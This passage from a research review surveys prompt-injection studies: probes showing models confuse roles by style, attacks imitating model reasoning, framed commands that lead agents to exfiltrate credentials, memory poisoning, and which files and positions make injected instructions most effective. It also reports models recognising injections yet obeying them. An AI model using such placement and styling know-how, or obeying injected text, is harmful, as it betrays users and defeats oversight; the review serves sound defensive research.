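The tags had some effect. In one model, the user score fell from 99.7% under the genuine user tags to 87.6% under the tool tags, while the tool score rose from zero to 9.3%. In another, the user score fell only slightly, from 88.2% to 85.2%. Style outweighed the tags from the early layers on, and no later layer restored the tagged role.

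### Do role scores predict successful attacks?

Ye and colleagues first studied attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning. A model normally acts on its earlier reasoning without re-examining it, so outside text that passes for reasoning would have unusual influence. They tested six OpenAI models that gave harmful answers to at most 4% of plain requests. With imitated reasoning in the user's message, the attacks succeeded 60% of the time on average. The success rate exceeded 80% on the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and ranged from 17% to 52% on the GPT-5 models.

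Resemblance to the model's reasoning affected the attack's success much more than the quality of the argument did. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, but removing the resemblance while keeping the argument lowered average success from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the same change lowered the text's reasoning score from 79% to 29%. The model's genuine reasoning scored 68%, less than the imitation. Across 626 attempts with both versions, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest reasoning scores and 90% in the group with the highest.

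By June 2026, most leading closed models resisted this attack. In their essay for general readers, Ye and colleagues suggest that these models have learned to discount any text that looks like their reasoning, including their actual reasoning. They consider this a separate safety problem, because monitoring a model by reading its reasoning only works if the model acts on that reasoning.

Ordinary injections imitate a user, and users have no single style to add or remove, so Ye and colleagues varied the text around the command instead. They wrote 212 frames for a single command that told an agent to send out a file of credentials. Some frames identified the source of the following text in plain words, some borrowed other models' role tags, as ChatInject does, and 30 gave no sign of a role. They put the framed command into Wikipedia articles and had a gpt-oss-20b agent summarise them. The probe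 scored only the command, whose wording was the same in every frame.

Frames that explicitly attributed the text to the user made up 24% of all frames and 100% of the top 5% by user score. Ye and colleagues then ran 1,000 attempts and grouped them by user score. The agent sent out the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest, and the rate rose nearly steadily between them.

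The user score predicted success even in a regression that controlled for the role each frame declared (coefficient 6.01, standard error 1.30). The researchers added this control because frames that name the user might be better attacks for some other reason. Among frames that declare the same role, a ten-point rise in the user score multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. The relationship is strong, but it comes from one command and one model.

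### Which steps are causal?

The argument makes three claims: the wording of a text changes its role score, the wording changes whether the attack succeeds, and the role score explains the success. Ye and colleagues established the first two by changing the wording and measuring the results. Their evidence for the third is a correlation. A frame that names the user could raise the user score and separately make the command look more legitimate. Ruling this out requires an experiment that changes the activations while keeping the text fixed.

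*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) did this with steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations, or subtracts it from them, as the model processes text. On gpt-oss-20b, successful attacks had higher user scores than failed ones at all 12 layers examined, and steering along the direction from tool to user was enough to change the success rate. This supports the third link in the model that Ye and colleagues used for their agent attacks. But on Qwen3-30B, the user score did not predict success, and steering along the role direction did not change the success rate. Steering did change it along a different direction, which Russinovich fitted by comparing injections that succeeded with ones that failed. Russinovich calls the role reading a "model-specific correlate".

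The Qwen result complicates the general theory, because Qwen3-30B was also among the four models in which user-style text kept a high user score inside tool tags. Apparently, a model can confuse roles without that confusion determining which attacks succeed. The gpt-oss-20b result also needs qualifying, because in 96% of samples the probe scored the injected text as more like tool output than the legitimate record beside it. Successful injections had higher user scores than failed ones, but most did not stand out from their surroundings as user text.

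Russinovich also gives an example of a signal that predicts attacks without controlling whether they succeed. One direction in the activations cleanly separated attacks from other text, but steering along it barely changed the success rate (29.9% compared with 30.3%).

The effect of an intervention also depends on where in the network researchers make it. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two small models to separate commands the user wants carried out (instructions) from commands the user only wants summarised (data). To make sure the probes were not relying on quotation marks, they reversed the training data's link between quotation marks and role in the test data. The probes still ranked an instruction above a piece of data about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

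Yu and colleagues then paired requests for the weather with requests for a calculation, and copied the part of the activation along the role direction from one request to the other. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this never changed which tool the model chose when done in layers 8 to 16, but changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases when done in layers 18 to 22. They conclude that a text's role is detectable in a model's activations before that information can strongly affect what the model does.

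Their second experiment is harder to interpret than this suggests. Both requests in a pair came from the user, so they differed only in the tool they needed, not in role. If copying the "role" component makes the model choose the weather tool for a calculation request, then in the later layers that component must carry information about the model's next action. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs do not isolate role. The experiment is stronger evidence that a readable signal can have no effect in some layers than that role itself controls the model's behavior in others.

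Another test comes closer to replicating the original correlation. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) applied role probes to two newer open models, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each. On Qwen3.6-35B, the probe ranked a successful attack above a harmless input 82% of the time, but a failed attack only 63% of the time. On Gemma-4-26B, the figures were 80% and 76%. A detector that measures how far attention moves away from the user's task did better on successful attacks, at 95% on Qwen and 89% on Gemma.

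The direction of these results is consistent with role confusion, but Gupta and Tembey's test differed from the original. They measured how much the text resembled a system message rather than a user message, and they put the untrusted text below a label inside the user's message instead of in tool output. Russinovich looked for system-like injections in gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B and found none at the layers examined.

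### Can a model get the role right and still obey?

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides following the hierarchy into three stages. A model has to identify the instructions in its input, work out which of them take priority, and then produce a response that follows only those. Role confusion would disrupt the second stage because the model would attribute an instruction to the wrong source. A model could also identify the source correctly but rank the instructions badly, or rank them well but fail to follow that ranking in its response.

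Several studies have found failures of these later kinds. *Who is In Charge?*, by Zeng (2025), found that models register conflicts between system and user instructions more strongly than conflicts involving social cues, such as appeals to authority or majority opinion, but consistently resolve only the social conflicts. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes work by Leong in which a model could point out a forged claim of authority and, in some configurations, still make the tool call specified in the forgery.

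Gupta and Tembey report a larger count from Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and a probe had detected this in its activations. In 47.0% of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took a non-defensive action. In Fisher's tests, Qwen3.5 also often identified the injection and obeyed it anyway.

However, a model might recognise an attack and still assign its text to the wrong role. It might write that a passage looks like a prompt injection because it has seen many of them, while its activations still resemble those for user text. Dong and colleagues' figure therefore shows that models fail to act on what they detect, but not whether they assigned the text to the right role.

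*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) addresses the question more directly by testing eight models on conflicting system and user instructions. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and in others the channel made no difference. A model that consistently favours the user must distinguish the channels in some form, but it gives priority to the wrong one. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, although its activations could be used to predict which instruction it would follow. Steering raised the rate at which it followed the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. However, the predictive signal may reflect an early stage of the decision rather than the roles, and the paper tested steering on only four kinds of conflict in one model.

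Russinovich found an attack that seems to bypass role confusion in the untrusted text. The agent calls the tool the user wanted but fills in a value the attacker supplied, such as a different address. Probes on the injected text predicted the outcome no better than chance, but probes at the point where the model wrote the value ranked cases correctly 82% to 90% of the time. The model typically quoted the attacker's sentence in its reasoning before adopting it, so the instruction influenced the decision through text the model itself had written.

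A model can thus identify the speaker correctly and still disobey. Nobody has measured what share of successful injections each fault causes, and the share probably varies between models, as the steering results for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B suggest.

### Do models only memorise attacks?

Ye and colleagues also conclude that when current models resist injections, they do so by memorising attacks. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for role confusion. In an earlier test on 100 web pages, plain injected commands succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time against the other models. One of those other models, gpt-oss-120b, also had activations that gave user-style text in tool output a high user score, so something other than a correct reading of the role must have protected it.

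That protection could come from memorising similar attacks, but the model could also have detected that uploading credentials has nothing to do with summarising a page. Such a check does not depend on the command's wording, so it might work against new attacks. It also does not require the model to perceive roles accurately, which makes it a third possible explanation besides role perception and memorisation.

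The paper's abstract claims that, to a model, "sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one". Other results suggest this claim is too strong. In Fisher's small test, the genuine role determined whether Claude Opus 5 obeyed a plainly worded instruction. Zhan and colleagues sharply reduced attack success rates on three models by changing only the encoding of forged role tags. Genuine boundary tokens clearly affect some models' behaviour, even if an attacker can often overcome them.

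The probe results cover only four models, with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and outsiders can't probe the leading closed models. Ye and colleagues say that every model they tested separated user text from assistant text well, but that fewer separated reasoning well. Their most detailed results come from gpt-oss-20b, the model best suited to the method because, they say, it is unusually good at separating all the roles.

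A linear probe can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form or elsewhere. These probes read the activations of ordinary words but not those of the tags. A model could store the true role at the tag and look it up when needed, as in the two-layer rule that Edelman and colleagues describe. A low tool score on a word would not rule this out, although the models' behaviour under attack suggests that they don't use such a rule reliably.

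Published comments on the paper mostly accepted its diagnosis. Willison read it as confirming that models cannot yet separate privileged text from untrusted input, and that style seems to influence them more than it should. Schneier (2026) recommended the paper on his security blog in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, and his readers were more sceptical about a cure. Clive Robinson argued that role perception will never be infallible, because people have never managed it either, and compared prompt injection to the tricks fraudsters play on humans. Another reader compared role tags to in-band signalling, the old telephone design in which control tones shared a line with callers' voices, so a caller could imitate them. A third proposed marking every token of internal text with a character that outside text cannot contain, which is similar to the role embeddings some researchers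 build into models.

### Why early text looks like a system message

Cues other than style can also outweigh a tag. Researchers had noticed that moving an instruction between the system and user roles often doesn't change a model's behaviour, and that system messages lose priority as they get longer. Ye and colleagues suspected that models infer the system role from position. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and then inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system message, with its correct tags, at the 100th token.

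Untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell almost steadily from there. The genuine system message came later and scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. If tags decided the role, the score would have jumped at that message. When the researchers put the system message first, where it normally belongs, the score also fell quickly as the text went on.

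The model probably learned to link the start of the input with system text during training, because its format always requires a system message there. The probe could not have learned this link from its own training, in which every role appeared at the same positions. Other models may handle system messages differently, which Ye and colleagues leave to later work.

The researchers checked whether the scores relate to behaviour by giving gpt-oss-20b conflicting instructions from the system message and the user in 160 test cases. They measured the ratio of system score to user score before the model wrote anything. In 74% of comparisons between a case in which the user's instruction won and one in which it lost, the ratio ranked the winning case higher. Ranking by the number of tokens did so in 59%. The ratio is a useful predictor, but it leaves many of the failures unexplained, and again the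 researchers did not alter the scores directly.

An attacker who controls a web page gains little from this effect, because tool output normally arrives after the system message and the user's request. The effect is a greater risk for the developer, because a model like gpt-oss-20b may give a rule little of the authority its tag is supposed to provide if the rule comes near the end of a long system message or the software adds it midway through a session.

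## Why do models use some positions better than others?

A text's position affects how much a model uses it, as well as the role the model infers for it. Many models answer a question correctly when the relevant passage comes first or last in the input, but get it wrong when the same passage is somewhere in between. This is a position effect, a change in how much a model uses a text caused only by the text's position. Primacy is an advantage for early text, and recency is an advantage for late text. Nearly all the measurements below concern harmless facts that the user asked about, so they are only indirect evidence of what an attacker could do.

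### Lost in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues made the effect widely known with *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They gave each model questions that people had typed into Google, 2,655 in all, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer. A search system had picked the others as the most relevant passages without the answer, so a model could not find the right one by topic alone. The researchers then moved the answer passage and kept the rest of the input the same.

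They also tested the models with only the right passage and with no passages. The test with no passages shows how often a model can answer correctly from its training alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its three middle columns are for the tests with 20 passages.

| Model | No passages | Answer first | Answer tenth | Answer last | Only the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 53.8 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
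| Claude 1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 55.3 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with the answer in the tenth passage than with no passages at all. The other three models in the study always did better with the passages than without them. For Claude 1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, adding irrelevant passages lowered scores far more than changing the position of the right one. MPT-30B-Instruct scored 81.9% with the right passage alone and 56.3% with 19 others before it. Moving the right passage to the worst position tested lowered its score by only another 4.5 points.

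A second test used almost no natural language. The models received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the identifier paired with a given one. Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly wherever the pair was in the list, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when it was in the middle. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer context window dropped to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position.

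That model reached perfect accuracy on 300 pairs when the researchers put the requested identifier before the list as well as after it. Models of this kind process each token using only the tokens before it, so if the request comes last, they process the whole list without any information about which pair is needed. But the same change barely affected the curve for the Wikipedia passages, so finding a matching string seems easier than choosing among several plausible passages.

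Liu and colleagues also tested two simple explanations. The first was that models might have learned to trust early passages because search engines list the best results first. But the dip remained when the researchers shuffled the irrelevant passages and told the models that the order was random. The second was that training models to follow instructions might have caused the pattern, because the training examples often put the instruction at the start. But MPT-30B had the same U-shaped curve before this training, and the gap between its best and worst positions was nearly 10 points, compared with about 4 afterwards.

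### Later models and longer inputs

Several later studies looked for the dip and did not find it. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suggest that these studies differed in how full the context window was. An input of 32,000 tokens can fill one model's whole window but only a quarter of another's. They tested six open models, with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, on inputs that filled between 6% and 100% of each model's window. They put a short text with the relevant facts at the start, middle or end of irrelevant filler.

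Their measure of the dip adds up how far the middle falls below each end:

size of the dip = (accuracy at the start − accuracy in the middle) + (accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle)

The measure is zero unless both differences are positive. For hypothetical accuracies of 90%, 70% and 85%, the dip is (90 − 70) + (85 − 70) = 35 points.

On average, the dip was largest while the input filled up to half the window. Beyond that, the dip faded because early text lost its advantage but late text did not. With a full window, the models did best with facts at the end, worse with facts in the middle and worst with facts at the start. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-input tests, reports a similar pattern. With inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best with the most recent text, and in long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start.

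Veseli and colleagues' account explains much of the disagreement in the literature, since the studies that found the dip mostly used inputs of under 6,000 tokens, but it can't be the whole explanation. Zehle and Aßenmacher (2026), in *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?*, repeated the Wikipedia test on two models with 128,000-token windows. Their longest inputs had 100 passages and about 16,000 tokens, an eighth of the window. The table shows accuracy in per cent by the position of the correct passage.

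| Model | Start | One fifth in | Middle | Four fifths in | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.5 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 44.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 56.9 | 50.9 | 53.1 | 51.9 | 56.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored worst on text at the start of the input, even though early text should still have a clear advantage when the input fills an eighth of the window. Size may be the reason, because Liu and colleagues found that the smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, favoured only late text, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion favoured both ends. Qwen-2.5-14B also favoured both ends, but by no more than about 6 points, and its lowest score came a fifth of the way in. Its scores at the two ends varied by about 3 points between runs, so its curve is at best roughly U-shaped.

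Many real tasks need several passages at once. In *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced LongPiBench, a benchmark for such tasks that is unrelated to the LongPIBench of 2026. Each input is about 32,000 tokens long and contains about ten relevant items, which are table rows, entries from programming documentation or Wikipedia documents. In one experiment, the researchers kept the items together and moved the group from the start of the input to the end in 16 steps. In the other, they spread the items out in 16 steps, from touching to evenly spaced, with neighbouring items roughly 3,600 tokens apart at the widest spacing.

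Moving the whole group had a fairly small effect on the commercial models and the larger open ones, except in the programming task. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters still did badly when the group was in the middle, but the 14-billion version did much better. Spreading the items out hurt models of every size. When models had to find table rows or documents, performance dropped steeply over the first few steps and then more slowly. In the programming task, it varied by 20 to 30%. Tian and colleagues say they cannot explain either effect. Their result might matter for attacks that scatter an instruction over several notes in a document, as one of the disguises in *PIArena* does, but they tested only legitimate material.

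None of these studies tested a leading model of 2026. Even Zehle and Aßenmacher's paper, which appeared that year, used two models from 2024. Cost is one obstacle to testing the largest models at full length. Veseli and colleagues put the price of their full set of experiments on GPT-4 Turbo at about $10,000. The U-shaped curve is well documented for many older models, but the later results show that it changes with model size and input length, so a particular current model may not have it.

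### A worked example with four tokens

The main theoretical explanation begins with attention. Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

Suppose an input has four tokens, and each divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. The first token attends only to itself. The second gives half its attention to the first token and half to itself, the third gives a third to each of the first three, and the fourth gives a quarter to each of the four. After one layer, the last token has drawn equally on all four tokens, and no position has an advantage.

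In the second layer, the last token again takes a quarter from each of the four. These are now mixtures, however, and all of them contain some of token one. The first token's total share is the average of its shares in the four mixtures:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ÷ 4 = 0.521

Token two is missing from the first mixture, so its share is (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ÷ 4 = 0.271. Token three's share is 0.146 and token four's is 0.063. Earlier text gets a larger share because it reaches the end by more routes, both directly and through every token in between.

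Real layers do not replace their input in this way. Each layer adds what it computes to what it received, through what engineers call a residual connection. In the example, let each layer keep half its input unchanged and take the other half from attention. Two layers then give one quarter of the original input, one half of a single round of averaging, and one quarter of two rounds. For the last token's own share, this comes to

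(1/4 × 1) + (1/2 × 0.25) + (1/4 × 0.063) = 0.391

The other three shares are 0.255, 0.193 and 0.161. The last token now draws most on itself, next on the first token, and least on the two in the middle, so the shares form a U shape. The table also shows the shares for ten layers, calculated the same way.

| Version | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, attention only | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
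| Two layers, each keeping half | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| Ten layers, each keeping half | 0.874 | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| Ten layers, each keeping 95% | 0.126 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.682 |

If each layer keeps half of its input, the U shape disappears as layers are added. By the fifth layer, the last token draws less on itself than on the third token, and by the tenth, it draws almost entirely on the first. If each layer keeps 95%, the U shape is still there after ten layers. The causal mask favors early tokens, while the residual connection preserves each token's own contribution, so the result depends on the strength of each effect and the number of layers.

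The example leaves out most of what makes a language model useful. Its tokens attend equally to everything, whereas a real token can give most of its attention to one relevant word in the middle of a long document. It has no position encodings, which tell a model the order of the tokens. It also omits all training, the steps that rescale a token's values, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Its weights measure how much of each token reaches the end of the sequence, not whether the model can answer a question about that token.

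### From the example to real networks

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) proves a general version of the table's first row. In a network with a causal mask and no residual connections, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text. The proof relies on the standard attention formula, which can make an attention weight very small but never zero. As long as the network's own weights stay bounded, every layer therefore passes a little more of the first token to all the others.

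Many position encodings work against this by favouring nearby tokens. One common design, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. In a single layer, influence then falls steadily with distance. Over many layers, the early tokens' extra routes partly make up for the penalty, and Wu and colleagues calculated the distance at which the two effects balance and influence is greatest:

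distance of greatest influence = number of layers ÷ (e^m − 1)

Here m is the penalty per token of distance. With 24 layers, the peak lies about 228 tokens back for a penalty of 0.1 and 37 tokens back for a penalty of 0.5. More layers move the peak towards the start of the input, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end. Most current models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates each token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. Wu and colleagues found that RoPE can also favour nearby tokens, but much more weakly.

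Their theory without residual connections had an obvious problem, because real models have dozens of layers and do not draw everything from the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, put the residual connections back. They describe each layer as a mixture:

layer = (1 − λ) × unchanged input + λ × attention

In the worked example, λ is one half at every layer. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured λ for each layer of ten trained models by comparing the size of what the attention step adds with the size of what was already there. They proved that a smaller λ shifts influence towards recent tokens. They also found that in an infinitely deep network, the first token ends up with all the influence if and only if the λ values add up to infinity, as they do for any fixed λ above zero.

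They then compared the predictions with the models' actual behaviour. They measured how strongly a tiny change to the token at each position would alter the probability of the model's predicted next token. Each prediction's error was how far its weight would have to move to match this measured profile, as a fraction of the input's length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average error was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 when every layer kept half its input, and 0.09 with the measured values of λ. Assuming that every layer keeps half its input is hardly better than leaving the residual connections out, as the ten-layer rows of the table would suggest.

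The good fit partly reflects training as well as architecture, because λ comes from trained models. For the models with rotary encoding, the attention patterns in the calculation also came from trained models. The models with ALiBi provide cleaner evidence about architecture, because Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the text's influence on attention, kept only the mask and the distance penalty, and still got a close match. Most comparisons used inputs of only 256 tokens, with some additional tests at 2,048. The paper leaves the link between influence and retrieval accuracy to future work.

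### Is the pattern there before training?

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, studied networks with random weights instead of trained models. Before training, nothing makes a token favour one earlier token over another, so its attention is spread almost equally, as in the worked example. Chowdhury derived an exact formula for each position's resulting influence at any network depth and input length. According to the formula, influence rises towards the start of the input and has an isolated spike at the last token.

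An untrained Qwen2 model with 24 layers matched this prediction closely on inputs of 2,048 tokens (rank correlation 0.99). Removing the rotary encoding made almost no difference, because random vectors have no preferred direction and rotating them by different angles does not favour any position. After training, the model still had the U shape, but the most influential positions had roughly 1,000 times the influence of the least influential, up from roughly 100 times before training.

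Chowdhury calls the middle a "factorial dead zone" because one term in the theory shrinks with the factorial of the number of layers. For a network with 24 layers, that term would be about 4 × 10⁻²³, far smaller than the measured gap. But the term comes from the version of the theory without residual connections. As Chowdhury acknowledges, these connections let text in the middle skip most of the averaging, so much more of it gets through. A thousandfold gap in influence also doesn't imply an equally large gap in accuracy. Qwen-2.5-14B, a later and larger relative of the model Chowdhury trained and measured, was only about 6 points less accurate at its worst position than at its best.

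Position encodings evidently contribute to the position effect in some trained models, though by very different amounts. The stronger conclusion, that they are a symptom and not a cause, therefore also goes too far. It is well supported for untrained networks, but in trained ones, changing only the encodings can change the curve a great deal. Zehle and Aßenmacher left the weights of Llama-3.1-8B alone and added 10,000 to the position numbers of all the text in the second half of the passages, so that the model treated the two halves as far apart. With 100 passages, this raised accuracy from between 27% and 45%, depending on position, to between 50% and 53%. The same change did little for Qwen-2.5-14B.

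Older evidence on the causal mask is similarly mixed. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, a model whose first half has no causal mask, so each passage can draw on later ones. On inputs no longer than those in its training, its best and worst positions differed by only 1.9 points, but on longer inputs it showed the U-shaped curve again. The mask can't be the only cause if a model that reads its passages without one can show the same pattern. In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) list the extra conditions under which their equations produce a U-shaped curve, and state that they have not proved that masks and residual connections always produce one.

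Training data can also produce the pattern. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find, among eight labelled items, the one that matched a final query. When the matching item was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favoured early items but showed no U-shaped pattern. When the match was always first or last, networks with position encodings became accurate at both ends and poor in the middle. A network with a causal mask and no position encoding learned to favour only the start.

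This is compatible with Chowdhury's finding of a U in untrained networks, because Chowdhury measured how strongly each position affects the network's output, while Wu and colleagues measured whether a trained network gets the answer right. An untrained network gets nothing right at any position. The most reasonable reading is that the architecture makes a network favor certain positions before training, and that training then strengthens or weakens this bias depending on where useful text tends to appear. Veseli and colleagues suggest that models see mostly short texts in training, which might explain why the U is clearest in short inputs, but they did not test this.

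### Boundaries inside the input

Most of this theory treats the input as one uninterrupted stretch of tokens, but retrieved documents, emails and tool results come in blocks, which a model may treat as units. *Attention Basin* (2025) measures position effects at the level of blocks. It gives a model a fixed instruction, a series of placeholder documents and a query, then averages the attention from the query's tokens to each document over many such inputs. About 400 inputs are often enough for a stable profile, and for some models the basin, a dip in attention to the middle documents, is visible after one. The profile comes from the network's first attention layer, where the preference for certain positions is least mixed with the meaning of the text. Measuring this profile is the first step of a method called AttnRank.

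This kind of profile can't show by itself whether the basin comes from the order of the documents or from the delimiters between them. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change the delimiters while keeping the documents in place.

In a related comparison, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents with nothing between them. Influence varied smoothly across the joins in the untrained network but peaked sharply at each join in the trained one. The model had learned to respond to a sudden change of content even without a marker. This fits the evidence that models infer structure from the text itself as well as from role tags, and suggests that deleting every delimiter from a web page would not stop a model from dividing it into parts.

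Chowdhury goes further and argues that every stretch between two boundaries has its own small U, including stretches between delimiters. If so, the start and end of an email would have an advantage even when the email is in the middle of a long input, and an attacker could target the start or end of a document without knowing where the document will appear in the input. The claim about delimiters is still a hypothesis, because the excerpts had no delimiters and the experiment measured influence in one small model.

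### Finding a fact and obeying an instruction

Following an injected instruction takes more steps than retrieving a fact does in these tests. In the Wikipedia experiment, the user's question indicates what to look for, and the model succeeds if it finds the matching passage and repeats the answer. The user doesn't ask for an injected instruction, so the model has to take it in while working on something else, treat it as a request, and give it priority over the user's request.

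Veseli and colleagues found in their second experiment that position mostly affected whether a model found the facts, and had much less effect on how it used them. For each set of facts, they asked two yes-or-no questions, one that could be answered directly from a sentence in the text and one that required combining sentences. When a model got the direct question wrong, it answered the harder one correctly in only 35% to 52% of cases, depending on the model, which is no better than guessing. When it got the direct question right, it answered the harder one correctly in 72% to 82% of cases, and its accuracy depended much less on position, for some models hardly at all.

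Obedience might not follow this pattern, because position can also affect how a model treats text once it has found it. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the input resembles a system message in the model's internal state, which could give an early instruction more authority without making it easier to find. Models might also be more likely to follow an instruction at the end because it is the most recent request. Neither effect would appear in a test of fact retrieval alone.

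A model can also find an injected instruction and refuse it, as GPT-5.4 often did in Guo and colleagues' tests. A flat retrieval curve therefore doesn't guarantee safety. A model that finds facts equally well at every position will also find injected instructions equally well at every position, but it may still obey them more often at some positions than at others.

An experimenter could separate these steps by planting the same instruction at several positions and giving the model two tasks in separate sets of runs. One task would be to quote any instructions in the document, and the other would be an ordinary task. If the model quotes the instruction equally often at every position but follows it more often at the end, then position affects whether the model follows the instruction, not whether it retrieves it.

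## Does it matter where an injected instruction lies?

Several studies from 2026 place the same injected instruction in different positions and count how often an agent obeys it during an ordinary task. They disagree about which position is best for the attacker. Much of the disagreement arises because moving an instruction usually also changes the kind of file it is in, when the agent reads it, whether the agent reads it at all, or how close it is to a defender's warning.

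### The same instruction in a README and a data file

Guo and colleagues tested the widest range of locations. They built 30 long tasks across three testbeds. Each coding task joins two to five programming jobs, each tool-use task joins six to eight errands such as payments and travel bookings, and each workflow task takes the agent through GitHub, Slack, a team wiki and an issue tracker. The testbeds have 36 surfaces where an attacker could leave text, and 24 goals for the attacker. A script checked from the result of each run whether the attack had worked. The rates below are conditional success rates.

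In the coding testbed, GPT-5.4 followed instructions in README and to-do files 2.6 times as often, on average, as the same instructions in code or data files. Guo and colleagues call such differences the trust region effect. The table gives the rates in per cent for six of the seven goals. Its last column shows the results when the same instruction came at the end of the user's own request.

| Attacker's goal | README | To-do file | Code file | Data file | User's request |
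|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every file and save the list | 86 | 61 | 19 | 30 | 100 |
| Add a database function with a security flaw | 79 | 59 | 11 | 28 | 100 |
| Copy the system's account file | 17 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Write a discriminatory selection function | 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| Add a destructive shortcut to the command line | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 67 |
| Delete the system's account file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66 |

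The seventh goal, fetching a web page and following its instructions, failed in all four kinds of file.

Nearly all of the 2.6-fold difference comes from the first two goals, which look like ordinary project chores that one would expect to find in documentation. With ten tasks and three positions, each README figure comes from about 30 runs. For the file-listing goal, the estimated range for the true rate is 70% to 94% in a README and, if data files had at least as many runs, 17% to 48% in a data file, so chance does not explain the gap. Chance could easily explain the reversed order for the discriminatory function.

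The tasks may account for part of the effect. Every coding request began by asking the agent to get to know the project and skim any setup notes or documentation. This gives the agent some reason to treat a README, but not a data file, as part of what the user wants done. Guo and colleagues report no version without that opening. They also say that they use "trust" to describe the agents' behaviour and did not measure it inside the models.

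Other agents were vulnerable to instructions in other places. In the tool-use testbed, GPT-4o obeyed 55% to 64% of instructions in web pages and reviews, depending on the group of goals, but only 19% to 36% of those in emails. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to instructions in shared documents and calendar entries. Even instructions in a README are not always more effective than those in code. Day and colleagues planted instructions in ten projects and had gpt-oss-120b explore them. The attack succeeded in 25.7% of sessions when the instruction was in the README, and in 38% when it was in a source file two directories down.

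The choice of surface can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. When Guo and colleagues moved a fixed instruction from a random surface to the one that had worked best in earlier runs, GPT-4o's conditional success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 38.8% to 77.1%. The rate for unfamiliar goals rose from 25.6% to 34.7%, which could be chance with 30 test cases. They also trained a model to choose both the wording and the place of an attack, and it generally did better than a model trained only on wording that then had to choose a place. An attacker doesn't need a clever selection method, though, because GPT-5.4, when prompted to pick promising places, did no better overall than a fixed ranking of surfaces by past success.

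The most resistant models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, obeyed the fixed instruction in at most 2.6% of runs in any testbed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it in 67.0% of the coding runs and 65.3% of the workflow runs. An effect of location cannot be measured in a model that almost never obeys. A low rate also does not always mean that the model recognized the injection as an attack, since GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mostly ignored failed injections instead of refusing them.

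### Start, middle and end

Guo and colleagues also varied the instruction's position within each surface. Day and colleagues did the same in README files, with a plain and a tagged instruction. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, tried three positions in an attack on an agent's memory, the notes it keeps from one session to the next. Their attacker hides a rule in a quiz question that the user gives the agent, and the attack succeeds if the agent saves the rule. They tested two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw, each with three models.

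| Test | Start | Middle | End | Larger than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, coding, GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% | No |
| Same study, workflow, GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% | Probably not |
| Same study, tool use, GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% | Probably |
| Day and colleagues, plain instruction, gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 4% | 2% | Probably, from start to end |
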